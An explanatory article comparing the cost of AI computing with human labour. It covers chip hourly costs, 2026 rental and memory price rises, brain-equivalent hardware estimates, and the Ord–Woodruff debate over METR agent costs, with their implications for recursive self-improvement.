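# The cost of computing relative to human labour, and who has enough of it to run self-improving AI

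## What is being compared, and why it matters for self-improving AI

The cost of computing relative to human labour is the price of having a machine do a piece of work compared with the price of having a person do it. AI systems now write software and carry out parts of scientific research, so employers can compare these prices for individual tasks. This work includes AI research, so an organisation that can buy research from AI systems can use it to build better ones. How many organisations could do this depends on how much the systems cost to run and who can get the hardware.

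### Compute and its uses

Compute means processing capacity for AI. AI programs consist largely of multiplications and additions on long lists of numbers, and an AI chip performs thousands of these at the same time. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers rate a chip by how many floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, it can perform per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

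Developers use compute for experiments, training runs and inference. An experiment tests an idea, often by training a small model. A training run is the long computation that produces a finished model. Inference is running that model afterwards, for paying customers or the developer's own staff. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which covers both experiments and training runs.

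*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese developers. Most of the remaining spending went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released.

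An AI system that does research needs compute both for inference, to reason and write code, and for running the experiments it designs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats human research labour, inference for research, experimental compute and training compute as separate inputs to AI progress. Developers publish little about how they divide their spending among these inputs. One of the few clues is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

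### From a purchase price to an hourly cost

A buyer pays for a chip once and uses it for years, while an employer pays a person for time worked. To put the two on the same footing, one spreads the purchase price over the chip's hours of service, adds the running costs and corrects for idle time:

hourly cost = (purchase price ÷ hours of service life + power and upkeep per hour) ÷ share of time in use

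Suppose a chip and its share of the server and network cost $42,000 and last four years, or about 35,000 hours. The purchase then comes to $1.20 an hour. Electricity, cooling and repairs add $0.30, for a total of $1.50 an hour, whether the chip is busy or idle. If the chip does useful work three-quarters of the time, each useful hour costs $1.50 ÷ 0.75, or $2.00.

This result depends a good deal on how often the chip is idle and how long it lasts. A useful hour costs $6.00 instead of $2.00 if the chip is busy only a quarter of the time, and $3.60 if it lasts two years instead of four. Doubling the cost of power and upkeep raises the figure only to $2.40.

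Real data centres show a similar pattern. Epoch AI modelled a one-gigawatt site belonging to a US hyperscaler, one of the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres, and estimated that it costs about $8.5 billion a year. The estimate rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity is a small part of the total, at roughly $0.6 billion a year, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% and an extra 14% for cooling and other overheads.

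The simple formula leaves out one expense, the return the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. Epoch AI includes it through a capital recovery factor, which uses a service life and a rate of return to calculate the fraction of the purchase price to charge each year. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking. It gives $1.15 an hour for the invented chip, close to the $1.20 from plain division over four years. SemiAnalysis' *Total cost of ownership*, a short guide from a firm that studies the chip industry, lists more items beyond the purchase price, including host computers, power delivery and buildings. Two careful analysts can therefore reach different hourly costs for the same chip because they count different expenses.

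An organisation that rents chips can skip most of this. Cloud companies charge a flat rate per chip-hour that covers energy and network connections, though Epoch AI cautions that rental rates overstate the cost to developers that own their hardware. Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for the companies in their comparison.

### From chip-hours to finished work

Employers care about the price of a finished task, and the number of chip-hours a task takes varies enormously. The usual measure is the cost ratio, which is the cost of using an AI system for a task divided by the cost of having a person do it. The person's cost should include pay, benefits, taxes and overheads per hour worked.

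Suppose this comes to $100 an hour, and a task takes a person one hour. If a system finishes the task in ten chip-hours at $2.00 each, the computing costs $20, a ratio of 0.2. If a system tries many approaches in parallel and uses eighty chip-hours, the computing costs $160, a ratio of 1.6, on the same hardware at the same hourly price. The human and machine costs are equal at fifty chip-hours. The machine's cost should also include failed attempts and any human time spent checking the output.

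A wage can also be converted into a hardware budget. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), an early attempt to estimate when hardware would match the brain at a similar cost, equates $100 an hour over three years with $2.6 million up front. That sum assumes the machine runs day and night, unlike a human employee.

Even a busy chip performs well below its rated peak, because it spends part of each second waiting for data. Denain and Wu assumed that developers get 15% to 35% of the peak in the main phase of training, and less in reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model learns from trial and error. At 25% of its peak, an H100 performs about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour. A dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

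Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a real price for machine research. Anthropic is one of the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time. Its agents (AI systems that work through many steps unsupervised) spent 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety and used about $18,000 of compute. That is about $22.50 per agent-hour, far below the full hourly cost of employing a researcher. However, an agent may make more or less progress in an hour than a researcher would, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

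### Recursive self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The term "recursive self-improvement" came later, and writers have used it in different senses. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) sets out dozens of related definitions from Good onwards. Some looser uses would fit almost any technology that helps to improve itself. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says the field has not reached this point.

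A middle definition of recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. This covers partial automation and allows the process to be fast or slow. Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable only when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". A system that matched a good researcher at ten times the price would not meet that definition.

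A software intelligence explosion is very rapid recursive self-improvement through better software alone, with the stock of chips fixed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish it from feedback loops that run through hardware, in which AI might design better chips, or AI and robots might build more of them. The hardware loops have long delays because factories need many months to adopt a new chip technology and produce it in quantity, and a new factory takes years. The main delay in the software loop is training a new model, which they estimate takes about three months. They also expect developers to automate software research first, since it needs no physical work.

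Good treated such an explosion as certain once the machine existed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it need not follow even from full automation, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. For Davidson and colleagues, the test is whether doubling research effort more than doubles the output. If it does, each round of improvement arrives sooner than the one before. They give this about a 50% chance for software alone, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

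### The argument from cost to access

If an AI system can do the same research as a human for less money, the size of a research workforce comes to depend on budget and hardware instead of recruitment. Skilled AI researchers are few, take years to train and can turn down job offers, while copies of a model can start work as soon as there are chips to run them.

If chips are easy to get, many groups could assemble such a workforce and set it to improving AI, including universities, small companies and the governments of middling countries. If chips are hard to get, only a few groups could do so, even at a low price per hour. Claims about the price of machine work and the supply of chips therefore need separate evidence.

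There are two complications with the first step. The price of inference covers a machine researcher's reasoning but not its experiments. If testing each idea takes a lot of compute, the research will still be expensive even if the labour is cheap, and a shortage of compute for experiments could limit the pace however many machine researchers are working. A group also needs a sufficiently capable model. It can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can run, or pay to use a frontier developer's model on the developer's terms.

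### Unit price, total bill and access

Public discussion often conflates three claims: that a unit of machine work is cheap, that a company's computing bill is large, and that computing is available to outsiders. The bill is the unit price multiplied by the amount bought, so it can be large or small whether the price is low or high. Outsiders' access depends on whether the owners of chips have spare time on them and will sell it, so computing can be open or closed to outsiders at any combination of price and bill.

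OpenAI, for instance, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A company may spend that much because each hour of machine work is cheap, so the total is not evidence that an hour is expensive. A low rental price for one chip also doesn't imply that a newcomer could rent a hundred thousand of them for a year at the same rate.

Access to computing is also different from ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A developer can therefore reach the frontier without owning many chips if it can raise the money and find a supplier willing to rent to it.

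### Why speed raises the stakes

When AI progresses at an ordinary pace, a group with less compute can follow behind the leader. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a group with one-ninth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about two years, if it learned the better algorithms. Denain and Wu note that a follower who learns what works can also skip much of the leader's experimentation, although the three companies they examine give only weak evidence on how much this saves.

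Catching up takes time, and a software intelligence explosion would make each month of delay a larger setback. If AI progress ran at three times its usual pace, a follower that learned of each advance six months late would trail by eighteen months of progress at the old rate. Buying more chips would help only slowly. The world's computing capacity for AI doubles about every seven months, on the Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, so an explosion lasting only a few months would run mostly on existing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that the passage from human-level to superintelligent AI could take a few months or years.

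Davidson and colleagues conclude that the owners of existing chips and algorithms would control a software explosion. Whoever began with the most chips and the best algorithms could move fastest, and if the explosion went far enough, power could be concentrated in one country or even one company. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that small differences in technical skill between developers could grow into large gaps in capability, while laws and regulators lagged behind. Both describe what would follow from an acceleration that nobody has yet observed. If progress depended instead on building new chips and factories, Davidson and colleagues would expect power to be spread more widely, across the many countries and companies that supply them.

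## Calculations from hardware prices and the human brain

The number of groups that could afford machine researchers depends first on the price of computing. That price fell for decades, but in 2026 it rose for many people renting chips. In older work, researchers tried to estimate the price of a machine worker directly from hardware prices, by calculating what it would cost to match the processing of a human brain.

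### Computation per dollar

Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). The H100 still provided seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Across chip generations since the early 2010s, computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, a growth rate of roughly 32% a year.

The recent pace looks faster. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total rated performance of all the chips sold, across 24 chip models, by what buyers spent on them. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then close to 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales. The three-year trend therefore depends a good deal on which points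 in a chip generation's life the period starts and ends at.

Part of the long-run gain came from less precise arithmetic. Chips run about twice as fast when each number takes up half as many bits, and AI developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or even 4 bits. They can't reduce the number of bits much further, so future gains will have to come from elsewhere.

The price of computing also depends on the buyer. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Resellers were asking $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) by Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs. Google and Amazon avoid that margin by designing their own chips and paying manufacturers to make them. Based on what the chips cost their owners, Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times the performance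 per dollar of an H100 and Amazon's Trainium2 more than four times, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Customers who rent Google's or Amazon's chips pay a further markup, so the few companies that design their own hardware get the cheapest computing.

### Rental and memory prices in 2026

Rental prices also fell until late 2025. A one-year contract for an H100, a chip design from 2022, cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By April 2026 the price had risen to between $2.10 and $2.70, though most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips came into service.

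SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the rise at almost 40% between October and March. Demand for chips came from coding agents, image and video generators and open-weight models at the same time. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, and some sublet parts of their clusters. Half of the providers SemiAnalysis approached for as few as 64 chips had none to offer.

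Posted prices barely reflected the shortage. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 was $2.84 an hour in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, although on-demand H100s, which customers can rent without a contract, had sold out by February. Providers seldom change their on-demand rates, so in a shortage the chips run out before prices rise.

By 28 November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, a B200 for $9.52 and a B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). SemiAnalysis had put the B200 at $3.68 in April. The two series may not measure the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that rents for the newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, rose steeply. Readings can also change sharply in a short time. The rent for an H200, an H100 with more memory, rose 14.7% in a single week, to $6.88.

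Measures of rental prices differ even for the same chip at the same time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions priced the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Spheron found offers between $2.20 and $12.29 in July. A cost estimate that uses a single price for an H100-hour could therefore be off by a factor of two or more from the choice of price alone.

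The squeeze seems to exist mainly because demand has outgrown supply. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the world's capacity to serve tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. SemiAnalysis adds that if customers get back five to ten times what they spend on AI tools, rents could rise a long way before many stop buying. In that situation, the price of a chip-hour depends far more on the value of the work than on the cost of making the chip.

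Rising memory prices made things worse, because AI chips need a great deal of DRAM, a computer's fast working memory. A specialised form called high-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of the chip. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TelecomLead's *DRAM Revenue Soars 81% to $97 bn*. The market research firm TrendForce expected a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second quarter. It later projected rises of 13% to 18% for the third quarter and 10% to 15% for the fourth, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). If all these forecasts are right, DRAM will cost about four times as much at the end of 2026 as it did at the start. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire calculates that memory is back at its 2007 price, as TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress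 in a single year* (2026) reports.

These increases raise the price of AI hardware. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, and some data centre operators responded by delaying or dropping projects, which left fewer chips to rent. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that in August the companies that assemble Nvidia-based servers told large customers to expect price increases, in many cases of more than 15%, on systems shipping in early 2027.

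Little of this shows up in the long-run trend yet. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still puts growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year, but its data stop at the end of 2025 and cover the chip without its server. A 15% price rise would cut a year's gain from 49% to about 30%, so a buyer who budgeted on the old trend would get fewer chips than planned.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

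Better models can do the same work with fewer chip-hours, so the price of a result falls much faster than the price of computation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest dataset yet on the cost of running AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. They found that, for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a result that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two.

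Hardware explains only a small part of this decline. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, other causes must account for a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. The obvious candidate is better algorithms, which are estimated to cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Combined with the hardware trend, that gives a factor of about 4.5, just short of the fivefold fall at the bottom of the range. Thinner profit margins might make up some of the difference, as might models that developers have tuned to do well on benchmarks. The 2026 rise in rents looks small beside this decline. If rents had risen by the full 40% in one year, a fivefold fall would have become a fall by a factor of about 3.6.

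These figures show how the price of last year's level of ability has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues observed that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on using more expensive models, so a customer who always wants the best system may save nothing. If improving on the best models requires using one of them, the price that matters for self-improving AI is that of the newest systems, and the five- to tenfold decline mostly helps groups content to work some way behind the frontier.

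### Pricing a brain

Before AI systems could do paid work, researchers had no task costs to measure, so they based their estimates on the human brain. They estimated how many operations the brain performs per second, looked up the price of hardware with the same capacity, and converted that price to an hourly cost they could compare with a wage.

In a post for AI Impacts, Grace (2015) converted the best-known estimates of the brain's computing speed into hourly prices. Each FLOP/s of computing capacity then cost about $10⁻¹³ an hour, so Grace multiplied each estimate in FLOP/s by that price.

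The lowest estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked out how much computing a program needs to do the retina's job and scaled that up to the whole brain. He arrived at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. Grace converted this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which cost $3 an hour in 2015. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated 10¹⁶ operations per second, which cost $1,000 an hour.

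In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a particular brain in software, which depended on the level of detail. Simulating neurons as units that send pulses to one another would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Simulating the electrical behaviour inside each neuron would take 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry would take 10²⁵. At 2015 prices, these would cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. If computing kept getting ten times cheaper every four years, as Grace assumed, the three versions would reach $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055.

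AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* extended the exercise to three properties of the brain, using 2015 prices and a five-year hardware life:

| Property | Brain estimate | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s | $2 to $700 billion |
| Communication | 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS | $4,700 to $170,000 |
| Long-term storage | 10 to 100 terabytes | $0.007 to $0.07 |

TEPS (traversed edges per second) measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network, and is a rough stand-in for signals passing between neurons. One GTEPS is a billion TEPS. The three costs cannot simply be added together, because a machine bought for its communication capacity also comes with arithmetic capacity. AI Impacts also warned that the list might omit other substantial hardware costs.

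The calculated costs span an enormous range because they depend on what a machine has to copy from the brain. Hardware prices don't explain the range, since AI Impacts used a single price throughout. Moravec and Kurzweil made estimates for a computer that could do what the brain does by any means. The top of the range is for a machine that reproduces the brain's chemistry, most of which may be irrelevant to thought. Better measurements of neurons would not settle the disagreement, because it is over which of their activities count as computation.

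The communication range is much narrower, with its ends a factor of 36 apart, but it is no more trustworthy, because it rests on one way of translating neural activity into a computer benchmark. AI Impacts noted in 2017 that the range does not reflect doubts about the method itself. Its low end is also more than two thousand times that of the arithmetic range. If the brain's main strength is moving information, 2015 computers were much further behind it than a count of their arithmetic would suggest.

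### The AI Impacts formula

In 2017 AI Impacts turned the comparison into a forecast. The question was how long it would take for a dollar of hardware to do as many operations per second as a dollar's worth of human brain. The formula has three inputs:

T = log_R(H ÷ C)

H is the performance per dollar at which hardware matches a person, C is the performance per dollar of current hardware, and R is the factor by which C grows each year. After T years, hardware performance per dollar will be C × R^T, which equals H when T = log(H/C) / log(R). A negative T means that hardware has already passed H.

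AI Impacts calculated H from a wage of $100 an hour, which comes to $2.6 million over three years of continuous running (26,280 hours). This time it used a brain estimate of 1 × 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, derived from the communication benchmark. Dividing that estimate by $2.6 million gives an H of 0.4 × 10¹⁰ to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

C is the computing power per dollar that cheap hardware supplied in 2017, between 0.3 × 10⁹ and 30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. AI Impacts could base R on either of two price trends. Recent prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, and the 16-year rate gives an R of 1.16. Over the longer run, prices had fallen tenfold every four years, which gives an R of 1.78.

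The earliest date comes from the lowest H and the highest C:

- H ÷ C = (0.4 × 10¹⁰) ÷ (30 × 10⁹) = 0.13
- T = log₁.₁₆(0.13) = −14 years

The latest date comes from the highest H and the lowest C:

- H ÷ C = (13 × 10¹⁰) ÷ (0.3 × 10⁹) = 433
- T = log₁.₁₆(433) = 41 years

Counting from 2017, human-level hardware would arrive between 2003 and 2058 at the slower growth rate. With an R of 1.78, the same inputs give a narrower range of −3.5 to 10.5 years, or about 2013 to 2028. A machine that was useful for only 40 hours a week would be worth about $620,000 instead of $2.6 million, which would make both of the slower-growth dates nearly ten years later.

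AI Impacts then repeated the calculation with probability distributions instead of end points. This gave −14 to 22 years with the brain estimates above and −31 to 99 years with a much wider set. It weighted the narrower set at 60% and the wider set at 40%, and concluded that there was a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later. It said it was not confident in these numbers.

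### The same comparison at current prices

An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s, so at its 2025 price of $26,000 it supplies about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, a little above the top of the 2017 range for C. With this value for C, the recent growth rate of 49% for R and the original range for H, the formula gives −6 to 3 years. That would put the arrival of human-level hardware between about 2019 and 2028. Including the cost of the server and network would make both dates about a year later.

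Estimates of the brain's computing power have also changed. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. That is almost exactly the speed of one H100. The table sets each estimate against Grace's 2015 price for computing and the November 2026 rent of $2.95 an hour.

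| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Hourly price, 2015 | H100s needed | Hourly rent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 0.03 | $0.09 |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | $100 | 1 | $3 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 10 | $30 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | $1,000 to $34,000 | 10 to 340 | $30 to $1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, pulses | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion | 10 million | $30 million |
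| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 10 billion | $30 billion |

Three of the estimates now fall clearly below a $100 wage, and the AI Impacts range straddles it. But these figures understate the machine's cost because they assume the chip runs at its peak speed. At 25% of peak, every rent in the last column is four times higher. Matching the brain then costs $12 an hour by Carlsmith's estimate, still far below the wage, and $120 by Kurzweil's, just above it.

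Computing prices also fell more slowly than Grace had assumed. The cheapest of the Sandberg and Bostrom emulations was forecast to cost $100 an hour in 2027, but renting the hardware for it still costs about $3,000 an hour in late 2026. Rental prices overstate the shortfall because they include electricity, the rest of the server and the owner's profit, so purchase prices are a fairer comparison. AI Impacts put the cost of one FLOP/s at $3 × 10⁻⁹ in 2015, and an H100 bought in 2025 is about 114 times cheaper per FLOP/s, which is a tenfold fall roughly every five years. Some of that fall comes from the move to less precise arithmetic.

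Who could assemble a workforce of machine researchers depends heavily on which brain estimate is right. At Carlsmith's figure, a thousand machine researchers would need about a thousand H100s, which would rent for about $3,000 an hour. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each, they would need about a million H100s, more than half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Both numbers are consistent with the brain estimates.

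### Hardware without software

All of these prices are for hardware that matches the brain's speed by some measure, but that hardware would still need a program that can do the brain's work. Grace described two extremes. The brain may rely on simple algorithms, in which case someone with enough hardware would soon find software about as good. Or it may rely on algorithms that nobody has discovered, and no affordable amount of hardware could make up for not knowing them.

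The dates that have already passed provide a little evidence on this. Grace calculated from Moravec's estimate that brain-equivalent hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. No machine could do a typical professional's job then, or for years afterwards. Either Moravec's estimate was too low or software was a large part of the problem, and we can't tell which from the price record. Grace had noted in advance that if human-level hardware arrived without incident, we could at least rule out the view that hardware is nearly all that matters.

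Software can also be more or less efficient than the brain. AI Impacts called software human-level only if it used its hardware as efficiently as the brain does. A program that needed a hundred times as many operations for the same work would raise Carlsmith's $3 an hour to $300, and one that needed a tenth as many would lower it to 30 cents. The ratio probably varies from task to task. A model might write a routine program with far less computation than a human brain would use, but fail at something any new employee could manage, so no single factor will convert brain-equivalents into work.

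The hourly figures for renting a brain's worth of chips also exclude the cost of creating the software, which includes the training run and the experiments behind the model. This hardly matters to an organisation that only wants to use AI, because the developer has already paid. But an organisation trying to build each new generation of AI itself has to pay those costs every time.

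## Tests of what AI agents cost against human workers

AI agents now finish many software tasks that people have also done, so researchers can compare the cost of actual work. An estimate based on the brain, by contrast, gives the price of hardware that might be able to do a job. Much of the evidence on actual costs comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

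METR measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

To find a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, ranging from small computer operations to software engineering and machine learning research. The model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

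A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The model may take much more or less time. In a note for METR (2026), a co-developer of the method warned against reading the horizon as how long an AI can work independently.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

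METR also has token counts for most of its runs. Multiplying the tokens by their price gives the cost of an attempt, and multiplying the human time by a wage gives the cost of human labour for the same task. However, METR wants to show the best a model can do, so it lets each model run until more spending stops helping, and sometimes well beyond that. Its total spending on a model can therefore be many times what the result required.

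### Ord's estimate of hourly cost

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether longer horizons were coming from ever more lavish spending. If horizons triple each year and the cost of a task also triples, an AI system costs the same fraction of a human wage as before. If the cost of a task grows faster than that, the best systems become less competitive with people even as they become more capable. Ord measured this with an hourly cost:

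hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon in human hours

To avoid the problem of METR's excess spending, Ord used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows the time horizon that several models reached at each level of spending per task. Human performance on the chart is close to a straight line at $120 an hour, because a person costs about eight times as much for eight hours as for one. The models' lines rise steeply at first and then flatten.

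Ord marked two points on each model's line. The "sweet spot" is where the model is cheapest per hour of human work. The horizon grows faster than spending before this point and more slowly after it. The saturation point is where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, so doubling the budget adds about 7%. Ord acknowledged that the choice of 10% and 1% was somewhat arbitrary.

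At the task lengths where each model was cheapest per hour, costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, all far below the human rate. Hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the point where more spending stopped extending the length of task it could complete. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. On tasks of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, and would still fail half the time.

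Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable increases in spending. If so, a model might be able to do a day's work long before anyone could afford to use it for that.

Ord had doubts about the data because the OpenAI models looked surprisingly expensive next to the others. METR seemed to have estimated their costs from the prices of o1, an older and especially expensive model, and correcting this might make the estimates several times lower. The chart also covered only a few models, and Ord did not fit a trend to the points or plot hourly cost against release date.

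New models that are expensive at release may become cheaper later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) made this point about Ord's related argument on the inference costs that come with more reinforcement learning. A high price at release may therefore only delay a model's wide use.

### Woodruff's reply

Anders Cairns Woodruff replied on 27 March 2026 with an analysis of METR's data on individual runs. Woodruff argued that AI bills were rising because models were completing longer tasks, which would also have cost more for a person to do. If so, the relevant figure is the ratio of AI cost to human cost rather than the size of the AI bill.

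For each model, Woodruff selected the completed tasks that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. The cost of each run was its token count multiplied by a typical price per token. For recent frontier models, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost was about 3%, or $3.60 for each hour of work by a person paid $120 an hour. The ratio showed no upward trend across successive frontier models. Among successful runs, it also did not rise with task length, though this may be because models succeed only at the cheaper long tasks.

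Woodruff then calculated how fast horizons would have grown if users had refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. This required two curves for each model, one for its chance of completing a task of a given length and one for the chance that a successful run came in under the cap:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap

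The "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. Since 2024, horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. The tightest cap allows $3.75 for each hour of work by a person paid $120 an hour. Some models couldn't meet it at all, so the trend for that cap is based on fewer models.

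Woodruff attributes the disagreement to Ord dividing a spending limit by a time horizon, when the two depend on different tasks. GPT-5 completed tasks that take people one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method gives it a horizon in that range only if the limit is more than $10 per task. As the limit rises above $10, most of the additional successes are on tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. These successes raise the fitted curve and lengthen the 50% horizon, but the horizon is still much shorter than four hours. The calculation in effect divides the cost of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

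Woodruff found that Ord's method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, compared with the median cost of successful tasks near each model's horizon. Because that factor varies so widely, the method could also show a trend where there was none.

Woodruff applied a version of Ord's method to METR's newer data, using prices mostly from a marketplace for AI models, and got hourly costs of $5 to $59. All of these are below the human rate, so the prices that Ord had doubted were probably a large part of why some models had seemed to cost more than people. Ord commented on a draft of Woodruff's reply but does not appear to have published an answer.

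### What the two methods measure

Ord's figure is closest to the spending limit needed on every task to get a model's full advertised horizon, while Woodruff's is the actual cost of successful work of about that length. An employer pays for the tokens a run uses, regardless of the limit, so Woodruff's figure is much closer to the bill. The capped horizons also provide a fairly direct answer to Ord's question. If lavish spending had been driving the trend, capping it at a thirty-second of the human cost should have slowed the trend noticeably, but it didn't.

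The 3% figure still understates the cost of a finished task because it leaves out failed runs. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, each success takes two attempts on average and the ratio doubles to 6%. Failures can cost more than successes, since a model that is stuck may keep going until it reaches its limit. At the same failure rate, the ratio is 33% if a failure costs ten times as much as a success, and the machine loses its advantage if a failure costs about 32 times as much, not counting the cost of checking the work. When Woodruff included failed attempts, the median rose for OpenAI's early reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and o3) and changed little for most of the others.

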